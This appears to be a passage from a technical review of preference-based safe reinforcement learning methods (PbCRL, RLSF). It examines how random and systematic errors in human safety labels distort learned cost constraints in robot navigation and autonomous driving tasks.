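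On Goal, the navigation task, PbCRL kept a clear lead up to 10% noise. At 30%, its distance was almost five times as large as with clean labels and slightly worse than PPO-BT's. Even the result at 10% is a concern, because PbCRL without its dead zone had a similar distance with clean labels, 38.9, and that policy exceeded the cost limit by 40%. The noise test reports only distances, so it doesn't show whether the policies trained on noisy labels stayed within the limit.

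Li and colleagues say the dead zone buffers against moderate noise. That could be true on Goal, but on the blocked road the two methods barely differed at any noise level. Their other explanation, that lane lines and minimum distances between vehicles leave less room for the cost estimates to go wrong, fits the driving result better. They acknowledge in their conclusion that PbCRL assumes feedback without noise or inconsistencies.

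Random flips also hide how serious a violation is, because the share of mistakes no longer depends on how far apart two runs are. If a fraction $q$ of answers is flipped, the Bradley-Terry estimate for two runs compared many times is a gap of

$$\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The log-odds of a correct answer are 2.2 when 10% of answers are wrong and 0.85 when 30% are, whether the worse run had one extra collision or 180. This kind of noise therefore shortens the long tail that the dead zone is meant to recover.

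Lin and Brown also flipped preferences at random in their crowd experiments. Safety got worse as the noise increased, while task reward hardly changed. They infer that the robot's skills were still varied enough for its tasks. The flips also didn't affect the new task's reward, whereas the robot learned about safety only from the preferences. A designer who tracked only task performance could therefore miss the loss of safety.

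### Mistakes with a pattern

Randomly flipping answers is a mild test because the errors tend to cancel out. If fewer than half the answers about a situation are wrong, collecting more answers will usually reveal the right one. But when people keep making the same mistake, more answers only increase the program's confidence in the wrong constraint.

Suppose 2% of labels concern a cyclist hidden behind a parked van, and the labeller marks them all safe. The overall error rate is lower than any that Li and colleagues tested, but RLSF will get this danger wrong every time. A simulated labeller could reproduce the problem by ignoring every vase in the Goal task, and the true cost would then show how many vases the trained robot hit.

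People can also make systematic errors when they compare two bad runs. Early in training, both cars may crash. If people tend to choose the car that got further before crashing, the program may learn that driving faster is safer. Errors from random guessing mostly cancel out.

Checking a program against human judgement won't reveal a hazard that the people couldn't see. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of driving videos in seven scenarios to test whether a script's rankings seemed reasonable. They watched the same simplified bird's-eye views that the system was based on, with no camera footage. The comparison is fair because people and script have the same information. But if the view leaves out a patch of ice, they can agree about which car is safer and both be wrong.
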